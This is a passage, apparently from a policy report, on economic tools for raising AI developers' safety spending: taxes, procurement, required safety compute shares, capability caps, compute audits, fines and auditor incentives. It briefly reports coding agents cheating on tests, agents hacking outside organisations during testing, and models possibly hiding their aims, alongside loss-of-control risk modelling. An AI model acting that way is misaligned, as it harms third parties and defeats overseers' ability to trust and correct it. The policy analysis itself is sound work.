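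In a 2024 model, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how quickly society should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. According to Gan's summary, adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. The right pace differs between industries, because the same fault does far more harm in a power grid than in a spelling checker. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes set separately for each industry can produce the right pace. If a government can't set such taxes, banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen can still do some good.

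Gan contrasts this with work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which people learn about the risks by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. The case for faster adoption is strongest when a government can reverse a bad decision, so it applies much better to a chatbot that gives poor travel advice than to a system that could help start an epidemic.

### A tax on chips

A tax on AI chips would be easier to collect than a tax on danger, because officials can count chips. Jones raised the idea of using a chip tax to fund safety research but, as Gilson notes, hasn't fully described the policy. Goldman Sachs forecasts $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, or an average of $1.4 trillion a year. If half of that went on chips, a 1% tax would raise $7 billion a year, nearly four times what the main outside funders may give to AI safety in 2026.

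A compute tax would be a crude corrective tax because it would be the same whether a chip answers customers' questions, trains a dangerous model or runs a safety experiment. The economist Brian Albrecht objects that it would reduce output. Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026), a reply to Albrecht, concedes that the costs would be significant but defends the tax as emergency revenue if AI takes many people's jobs and government debt starts to grow out of control. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls policies designed to slow the adoption of AI "foolish" and blames slow adoption of software for part of Japan's long stagnation. These are good arguments against a heavy tax on all computing, but they are weaker against a 1% tax that pays for research developers neglect.

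A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would instead tax AI companies' equity. According to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, a public fund would hold the shares and distribute money to the public. This would spread the profits from AI more widely but do little to change a developer's financial reasons to spend on safety. If the fund owned a fifth of a developer, the other shareholders would bear four fifths of the cost of a safety project and receive four fifths of the gain, so a project that was unprofitable before the tax would still be unprofitable.

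A chip tax could even make AI more dangerous, if developers responded by cutting safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when this would happen. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning a race, while a disaster hurts everyone. The two outputs are

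performance: p = B × (performance compute)^β

safety: s = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ p^θ.

*B* and *A* measure how productive each kind of work is, and β and α measure how much each benefits from extra compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. *s* is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

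Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Here θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, α measures how much safety compute improves safety, and β measures how much performance compute improves performance. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a tax leads each developer to halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, a developer's chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80% to 85%, because lower performance makes safety much easier. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls from 80% to 77%, because the loss of safety compute matters more.

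Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, but nobody seems to have measured θ for real systems. How the revenue is spent could matter as much. In the case where the tax does harm, publicly funded research that made safety work about 19% more productive would restore the chance to 80%, provided developers didn't cut their own safety work in response.

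### Cheaper compute for one developer

A government could instead give cheap compute to a developer it trusts. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a small discount for one developer can make a disaster more likely. The favoured developer uses some of the extra compute to improve performance, and its rival spends less on safety to keep up. If the discount is very large, the rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero.

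That last result assumes that developers care about winning but gain nothing from a better system or an earlier finish. A real company with almost free compute would probably keep improving its products even without a serious rival.

The best recipient of a moderate subsidy depends on how strong the trade-off is. Jensen and colleagues tried halving the price of compute when one developer was twice as productive as the other. When the trade-off was fairly strong, helping only the leader was the safest policy, because a bigger lead eased the pressure to cut corners. When it was very strong, helping nobody was safest. When it was weak and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the laggard was better than helping the leader, because a wider gap would have pushed the laggard to take more risks.

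Subsidising the more careful developer doesn't reliably improve safety either. If one developer understands how hard safety is and the other thinks it is trivial, subsidising the first is better, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. But the subsidy can backfire when the two differ only slightly, or when the careful developer is careful because it would lose more in a disaster. In the second case, the careful developer won't cut many corners to keep up, so subsidising its less worried rival may do more good by easing the pressure on that rival. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, and did not prove them. They suggest studying discounts that require a developer to meet a set level of safety.

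Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find that taxing or restricting AI developers' resources doesn't always improve safety. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has enough to work on safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The three researchers also find that a government AI project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private developers to be more cautious.

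### The government as a customer

A government can reward safety through what it buys. Suppose it spends $200 million a year on a developer's models, $80 million of which is profit for the developer. If the government buys only from developers that have done the $50 million safety project, the project becomes worth doing, even though it would otherwise bring the developer only $10 million. The public also benefits if the developer offers the safer model to all its customers. Arbel proposes giving companies with strong safety records priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research.

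Government purchasing can reward safeguards only if the government wants them, and in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon did not. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

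Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", SAN reported. In March, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Hart (2026) reports that rivals such as OpenAI rushed to replace them. Competitors could win the department's business by accepting terms Anthropic had refused.

Courts have given Anthropic only limited protection. In August, a federal judge in California ruled in its favour on the basis of its constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But MeriTalk notes that the ruling didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and that the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June. Anthropic lost the September appeal, which concerned a separate exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one.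 The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

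The Pentagon's concern was understandable, because a commander needs a model that follows orders reliably and wouldn't want a supplier to be able to disable it during an operation. The military therefore has good reason to pay for that kind of safety. It objected only to limits on what it could use the model for.

Arbel cites the dispute as a sign of how much federal purchasing can matter even to a leading developer. The contract was worth at most 0.3% of Anthropic's current annual revenue. The department's power came more from its ability to keep Claude out of its contractors' work and from the risk that other customers would follow. An administration that wanted stronger safeguards could use the same power to demand them.

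If Congress wrote safety requirements for federal purchases into law, a new defense secretary couldn't drop them. Congress could also write "any lawful use" into law. Even under a strict standard, the armed forces would probably seek an exemption, and a developer could sell them a less restricted model while hospitals and schools bought the certified one.

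## Requiring a fixed share of compute or budget for safety

Taxes and subsidies change what safety work costs a developer, but the developer still decides how much to do. A government could instead require every developer to spend a set share of its compute or budget on safety. Proposals range from 5% to a third, and OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20% in 2023. A required share is easy to state, but a company can meet it with work that doesn't improve safety.

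### Spending a set amount or reaching a set level of safety

An input requirement makes a company spend a certain amount on safety, while an outcome requirement makes it reach a certain level of safety, regardless of how much that costs. Three federal proposals take the outcome approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a new regulator would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones.

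Requiring a specific outcome works well when a regulator can measure it, but nobody can yet measure whether a system more capable than its overseers would stay under their control. To check a fixed share, a regulator needs only two numbers, the safety spending and the total. The required amount also rises automatically as a company grows. If the requirement applies to every developer, none of them falls behind the others by obeying it.

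But spending more on safety doesn't guarantee a safer system. In the coding experiments by Zhao and colleagues, writing more visible tests for the compiler task widened the gap between results on visible and hidden tests by 25 points. A developer could have counted those extra tests towards a safety minimum.

Relabelling is even easier. The developer in the second section spends $60 million of its $1 billion research budget on pure safety projects. It could meet a 25% minimum by moving $190 million of its mixed projects into its safety budget and changing nothing else.

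An honest developer might also struggle to use the extra resources well. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 25%, its safety researchers would have about four times as many chips, but no more senior people to decide what to run on them.

Monitoring could use much of the extra compute. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute its work requires, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If that applied to everything OpenAI ran, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units of compute, or a sixth of the total. Monitoring could protect people from a misbehaving agent, but it wouldn't necessarily help anyone learn how to build a better one, so a law would have to specify whether it counts toward the required share.

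### OpenAI's 20% pledge and the call for a third

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge covered only compute already secured, the amount would not grow as the company bought more. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and sets aside 20,000 for safety. If its total doubles every year, it will own 1.6 million chips after four years, and the 20,000 will be 1.25% of them.

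The team that was supposed to use the compute lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given it the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

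OpenAI moved alignment research to other teams, so some of the compute may have gone to them. The company doesn't seem to have published how much it has used. The pledge came with no public figure for the total, no yearly schedule and no outside auditor, so nobody outside OpenAI could have proved that it was breaking the pledge, and OpenAI itself would have struggled to prove otherwise.

Gan notes that in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research and development spending, at its rate in the first half of 2026, would be about $6.5 billion a year. That is more than five times the second section's rough estimate of Anthropic's safety spending, though "ethical use" covers more than that estimate does. Bengio and his co-authors seem to have chosen a third to show how high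 a priority safety should have, rather than by calculating how much money researchers could use.

### Two plans from 2026

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, goes much further. It would require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for capability research. To estimate the effect, the group assumes that the requirement starts once AI can fully automate software engineering, but it thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down. The proposal is mainly meant to slow AI development, and the large share for customers lets companies keep earning money.

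The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies secretly spent all of it on capability research. It would rise if early results were good. A developer could get around the customer minimum by serving an outside company that generates training data and sends it back, so the plan would bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with their models.

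The AI Futures Project regards fixed shares as second best. It would eventually prefer an outcome requirement, in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. The group admits this is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

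In November, the pseudonymous author ptd (2026) made a smaller proposal in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. Developers would commit to using 25% of their compute for safety once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

The trigger is based on a comparison with the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which cost about $700 billion. The author estimates that the most damaging AI attack so far, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, cost $3 billion to $6 billion. If danger doubles with every five points, Chernobyl is about seven doublings above the theft, which gives a score of roughly 205. The author calls this calculation heavily simplified. It also treats the Binance theft as an AI attack, although at least one security executive has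 argued that most of it needed no AI.

The 25% figure also comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of construction costs. That share is mostly the cost of meeting required safety standards, so it shows how expensive it can be to require an outcome. It is little help in deciding how much an AI company should spend on research when nobody knows what standard that research could reach. ptd concedes that the proposal is "obviously, not enough" but defends it as something companies might accept, which could make stricter rules easier to introduce later.

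### What extra safety compute could achieve

Giving safety more compute leaves less for other uses. In Gan's model, a developer has just automated software engineering and starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At this split, it would take the developer 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI before then.

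Two kinds of risk contribute to that danger. State risk builds up every month that a developer has models at a given level, because they keep getting chances to do something their developers didn't intend. Step risk comes from each advance, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. A developer that takes twice as long over the same advance doubles its state risk and leaves its step risk unchanged, if nobody learns anything in the extra time. In the model,

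monthly danger = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−K),

where *K* is the stock of safety knowledge. Every increase of about 0.69 in *K* halves all the danger that follows, so knowledge gained early is worth more than the same knowledge gained late.

Adding compute for safety brings diminishing gains in knowledge. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the learning at 5% needs no dedicated compute. For example, developers learn from studying the models they already run.

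A regulator then decides how much service customers can lose. Gan calls this the service budget and sets it at 11.5% of what customers would have received over the 18 months. Customers would cut their least valuable work first, so they can give up more than a fifth of their compute without exceeding this budget. Their share falls from 45% to 35.2% and safety's rises from 5% to 14.8%, while capability research continues at full speed.

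| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until AI is 30% of the way to the final level, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, then falling in stages to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

The plans with extra safety compute all reduce service to customers by the same amount. A constant share, which most proposals describe, achieves about 17 of the 24 points of improvement. Changing the share once partway through achieves most of the rest. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the best of these plans lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the total danger over the 18 months falls by about half.

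The advantage of spending early depends on safety research being about as productive with weak models as with strong ones. The AI Futures Project expects extra time to be most valuable late, when AI systems could help with alignment. In Gan's model, the benefit of waiting could outweigh the reasons to spend early only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months. That seems possible if AI takes over much of the research.

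### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

The developer could also take the extra compute from capability research. Progress would then slow, which would give researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability but also expose the developer to state risk for longer at each level. In the baseline case, the extra learning matters more than the extra exposure, and a chip taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than a chip taken from customers.

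But slowing capability research also hurts customers, who get better models later and wait longer for the chips that research will free up once it reaches the final level. If customers could use all of those chips, their share would jump from 45% to 95%, so each month of delay would mean a large loss of service. Taking compute for safety from customers would then yield about a third more safety per unit of lost service than taking it from capability research. If customers couldn't use any of the freed chips, their share would stay at 45%, delay would matter little to them, and taking the compute from capability research would yield about a third more.

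The funding threshold is the customer share after the 18 months at which taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good. If customers would end up with more than this threshold, which is 63.5% in the baseline, they should give up the compute now. If they would end up with less, capability research should contribute. The threshold rises as customers give up more compute, because each further chip they lose hurts them more than the last. Once the regulator is willing to reduce customers' service by more than about 30%, capability research should contribute even if customers could later use every freed chip.

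The baseline answer also reverses when Anthropic's accounts are used. When capability research uses more than 64% of a developer's compute, moving one point of it to safety causes less delay, so capability research becomes the better place to take compute from, whatever customers can use later. Anthropic's stock market filing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more went to research, model development, free users and the company's own use of its models.

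If nearly all of that 73% was capability research, Anthropic should slow its research to pay for more safety work. But if free users and internal use accounted for ten points of it, the research share would be 63%, just below the reversal point. The equivalent figure for 2025 was 62%. Gan's conclusion therefore depends on a breakdown the accounts don't provide.

### Why these are conditional scenarios

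Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario: they show what follows if certain judgements about risk are right. The 75% risk and the assumption about how well safety research works both come from an AI Futures Project illustration, which the group offered "for the sake of example". The group imagined that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect.

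Gan assumed that safety research works and calculated how much an extra share of compute would help, so the fall from 75% to 51% isn't evidence that it works. The comparison between ways of spending the same budget is more useful, because the same source of compute is cheaper whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%.

The baseline also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. In a version where the danger continues, a constant safety share chosen under the same budget leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%. Gan also assumes that the developer obeys the rule and that a regulator can see exactly how the developer uses its chips.

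### Checking how a company uses its chips

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, explains that a regulator would need auditors to confirm both that the computers they can see are doing what the company reports and that the company has no others. Lifland argues that almost any rule to slow AI would need such checks, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody was watching.

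Dean and Larsen have the most detailed plan for this. Suppose an engineer runs an experiment on 1,000 chips for 96 hours. The company's database would record 96,000 chip-hours, the type of chip, the engineer's name, the code and data, and any AI agents that the experiment started. For customers' work, it would instead record the account and the model, and keep the text only if the customer's contract allowed it.

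The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit. If each of the 1,000 chips does as much work as 2.5 older ones, the experiment counts as 240,000 older-chip hours. AI systems and staff would label each job as capability research or something else, and the company would estimate how many chips sat idle.

An outside auditor would check the figures against the records. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its methods, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where false statements carry a penalty, such as in financial reports.

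To do this, Anthropic would have to change how it accounts for compute. According to Gan, the company's filing says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and the 6% estimate relied on staff labelling one week's work as best they could.

A company under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to understate its capability research, which it could do by misclassifying projects or using unrecorded computers. Dean and Larsen think their basic method wouldn't withstand this. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead its auditors, but this is a forecast for a system that no developer seems to have built.

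If the 6% means six points of a company's total compute, an audit of that quality could enforce a strict limit on capability research far better than a small minimum for safety. A developer that reported 15% for capability research might actually be using 21%, which would still be a large cut from the 64% in Dean and Larsen's example. But a developer that reported 5% for safety might be using none.

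### When safety and capability work can't be separated

The most serious objection to a safety minimum is that much research makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to do both, and doubts that a regulator, who knows less than the company, could tell how much of a project is safety research. A company could then call its favourite capability projects safety research, and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise.

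The problem matters even if companies are honest. Gan tested constant shares chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the baseline budget, not knowing this raised the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.2 percentage points, as long as safety work didn't also advance capability. Not knowing whether it did could raise the chance by almost six points. When safety work also advances capability, customers lose less from it than the regulator expected, so the regulator could have required more.

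To discourage companies from using their required safety compute for capability research, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the results and nearly all the code from research done with it. A developer that cheated would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every rival. The first section described this kind of free use as a reason companies underfund safety research, but here it gives them a reason to comply.

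However, a developer wouldn't want to publish experiments on its best models if they revealed how it built them, so it might study weaker models and learn less about the systems that matter. The plan would let developers withhold details such as a model's design, and auditors would decide on other exceptions.

Another answer is to limit capability research instead of requiring safety research. Dean and Larsen would cap it at, say, 15% of compute and count every mixed project towards the cap. Auditors would then only have to check that a project did little for capability, without certifying that it was good safety work or even safety work at all. Most of the remaining compute would go to serving customers, a use that is easier to recognise. In one of their examples, a developer cuts capability research to 19% and gives about half its compute to customers. Only 11% goes to other research, so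 auditors could concentrate on a fairly small part of the total.

This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to decide whether the 11% is free of capability research, and a company has as much reason to mislabel work under a cap as under a minimum. Westover and Sheffield accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition. They want a definition that experts would apply consistently, even if they disagreed about how useful a project was.

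A cap also doesn't guarantee any safety research. A developer could use all the compute it took from capability research to serve customers, and earn more money. The cap does mean that a developer gives up less by doing safety research, since those chips could no longer go to capability research. But alignment projects that also improve the product, such as stopping coding agents from cheating, would count toward the 15%. A developer might drop some of them to make room for projects that improved its models more.

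Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would need to use the year to prepare stronger rules. Even if the cap only moved chips to customers, it would still give existing safety researchers that extra year.

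A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would, from April 2027, limit the share of compute that the largest developers use for research and development on their most advanced models. From July, a state agency could also set a minimum for safety, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also supports it, but reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, is worried about limits set as a fraction of compute.

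The bill doesn't yet give a percentage for the cap. It would let each developer choose how to measure its computing power, and Lifland and colleagues warn that a company could pick whichever method made its research share look smallest. Independent checks of the figures wouldn't start until October 2028, so for the first 18 months California would enforce the cap using the companies' own figures.

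## Rules backed by fines, audits and disclosure

The AI safety rules now in force in Europe and California require developers to assess risks, publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but they don't require developers to spend any particular amount on safety. A developer that cares only about profit will obey such a rule if breaking the rule would cost more than it would earn. By that measure, European fines are large enough to affect some decisions, but California's are tiny. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House has no fines.

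### What a fine has to outweigh

The expected penalty for breaking a rule is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion of turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. If it has a 20% chance of getting caught and paying the maximum, its expected penalty is €300 million.

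Suppose this developer can release a model in June without the tests the law requires, or in July with them. The extra month would bring in €400 million of profit, while breaking the rule costs €300 million on average, so the developer releases the model in June. If the tests took only a week, waiting would cost about €93 million, and the developer would run them.

| Chance of paying the maximum fine | Expected fine | Longest delay the developer would accept to avoid it |
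|---|---|---|
| 5% | €75 million | About 6 days |
| 20% | €300 million | About 3 weeks |
| 50% | €750 million | About 8 weeks |

A developer would probably expect to pay less than the maximum. The Commission must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

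The maximum fine also lags behind revenue when a company grows quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so 3% of it rose from about $170 million to about $2 billion. If "preceding" means the year before the decision, the limit on a fine imposed this month would be much closer to $170 million.

The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model. It can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. If a fifth of the developer's turnover came from Europe, two months off the European market would cost it nearly €1.7 billion in sales, more than the maximum fine.

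Competition raises the fine needed to change a developer's behaviour. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models two developers that divide the income from their products in proportion to their speed. Suppose the market is worth €400 million a month, precautions cost each developer €100 million a month, and skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Skipping precautions then raises a developer's profit by €140 million a month, whatever its rival does, so only an expected penalty above that amount would make it comply.

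As with an agreement to slow down, complying costs each developer less if its rival also complies. Here it costs €100 million a month instead of €140 million. These figures leave out any larger prize for finishing the race first, which would require a larger fine.

### What the main rules require

| Rule | Main duties | Must the developer hire an outside auditor? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
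| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect models from attack | The Act itself doesn't say so | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on models, report critical incidents | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
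| White House accord | Form a safety team, hire an auditor, set internal controls | Yes | None |

These rules set no minimum for safety spending, unlike the required shares in the previous section. The European duties come closest to requiring a result. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk", those that could do very large-scale harm, must test them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks, and keep the models and their hardware adequately secure. Developers still judge how much testing is enough and how far to reduce a risk. They can comply by following an approved code of practice or by showing the Commission that another method works.

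California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more on public disclosure. A large developer's framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that a developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework.

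The fines are very small for companies of this size. The limit is $1 million, and Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the limit applies even to an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, though victims could still sue for their losses.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have been much stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits and set fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, that would have meant fines of up to $100 million and then $300 million. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53 was also stricter at first, with a maximum fine of $10 million that was later reduced, according to a California State Assembly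 analysis.

Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A promise only to "consider" the result of a particular test is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to delay any model that fails it. A regulator could prevent such weak promises by setting minimum requirements for the frameworks, but it would then have to know which tests matter.

New York's law is similar to California's, and Illinois has also passed rules on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic has supported several such state laws but now considers them too weak. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block dangerous models and impose fines that are tied to worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

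### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

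The original accord had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

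A company that missed these deadlines would pay no fine, but it would embarrass itself in front of a president who has shown, in Anthropic's case, that he is willing to cut off a developer's government business. The risk of losing that business could make companies hire auditors on time, but it is less likely to make the auditors thorough, because the administration can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor but not how carefully the auditor works.

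### The first enforcement cases

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after their agents hacked outside organisations during tests and after it found that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. The first requests under the new powers concern security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

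*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers that. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, but *Article 55* requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development.

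If the exemption covers these incidents, the expected fine for a similar one is zero, however high the maximum. The fines would then give a developer a reason to test a model carefully before selling it, but no additional reason to contain it during research. Agents can do serious damage at that stage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

California is also investigating that attack. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the state served the subpoena in late September. Any fine under SB 53 would be trivial for OpenAI, but the investigation could uncover facts that damage its reputation.

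### Disclosure and reputation

Disclosure rules can affect a developer's profits even without large fines. If a developer has to report an accident or publish its test results, customers may leave, investors may demand changes and researchers may work elsewhere. The law firm Steptoe lists lost goodwill among the possible consequences of breaking California's SB 53. If an incident report drove away 20 business customers that each brought in $400,000 of profit a year, the developer would lose $8 million a year, eight times the law's maximum fine.

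Disclosure works best if people can compare companies. A table of how often each developer's agents exceeded their instructions, measured the same way for every developer, would be much more useful to customers than a hundred-page framework in each company's own terms. Even with good information, customers have little reason to punish a developer for risks to strangers.

Having to publish bad results can discourage a company from looking for them. Suppose an extra test costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault whose disclosure would cost $50 million in lost business. A developer that thought nobody else would find the fault would expect to lose $6 million by running the test. A disclosure rule therefore works better if it also specifies the tests or lets outsiders run them.

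Even if customers ignore the reports, governments and insurers can use them to learn which safeguards work, and researchers can use them to choose problems to study. But publishing too much detail could help criminals or rivals, as Anthropic argued when it removed evidence from METR's assessment.

### When the audited company pays

An outside auditor can check claims that customers can't. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose the contract for reporting too many problems. For example, the energy company Enron paid its financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the following year after an accounting scandal.

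Better evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. When the researchers had the pollution measured independently, the figure was 59%.

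The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each mattered. It is still strong evidence that the usual audit arrangement can fail badly and that a better one can change what companies do. AI audits will be harder to fix this way, because a second inspector can check a pollution reading by repeating it, but inspectors may reasonably disagree about whether a model is hiding its aims.

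Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the factories did. Six developers have only three months from signing to find one. An early draft of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. If few qualified auditors exist, a company may have to choose between an auditor that lacks expertise and one that already depends on the company for access or income.

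### Paying auditors to look carefully

Governments could pay auditors themselves, but the wrong payment can make audits useless. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private auditors that choose to be careful or careless. In the paper's main example, careful auditors catch 60% of unsafe developers and careless ones catch none. Developers can see how careful an auditor is before deciding whether to develop AI safely.

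Suppose being careful costs an auditor $1 million, and the government offers $1.2 million for each unsafe developer the auditor catches. Developers that face a careful auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and loses $1 million, while a careless auditor would lose nothing. Auditors therefore learn to be careless, and developers go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors by default and taking the money back if they miss unsafe behaviour. A careful auditor now deters developers from cutting corners, keeps the $1.2 million and comes out $200,000 ahead, while a careless one misses the corner-cutting, loses the payment and breaks even.

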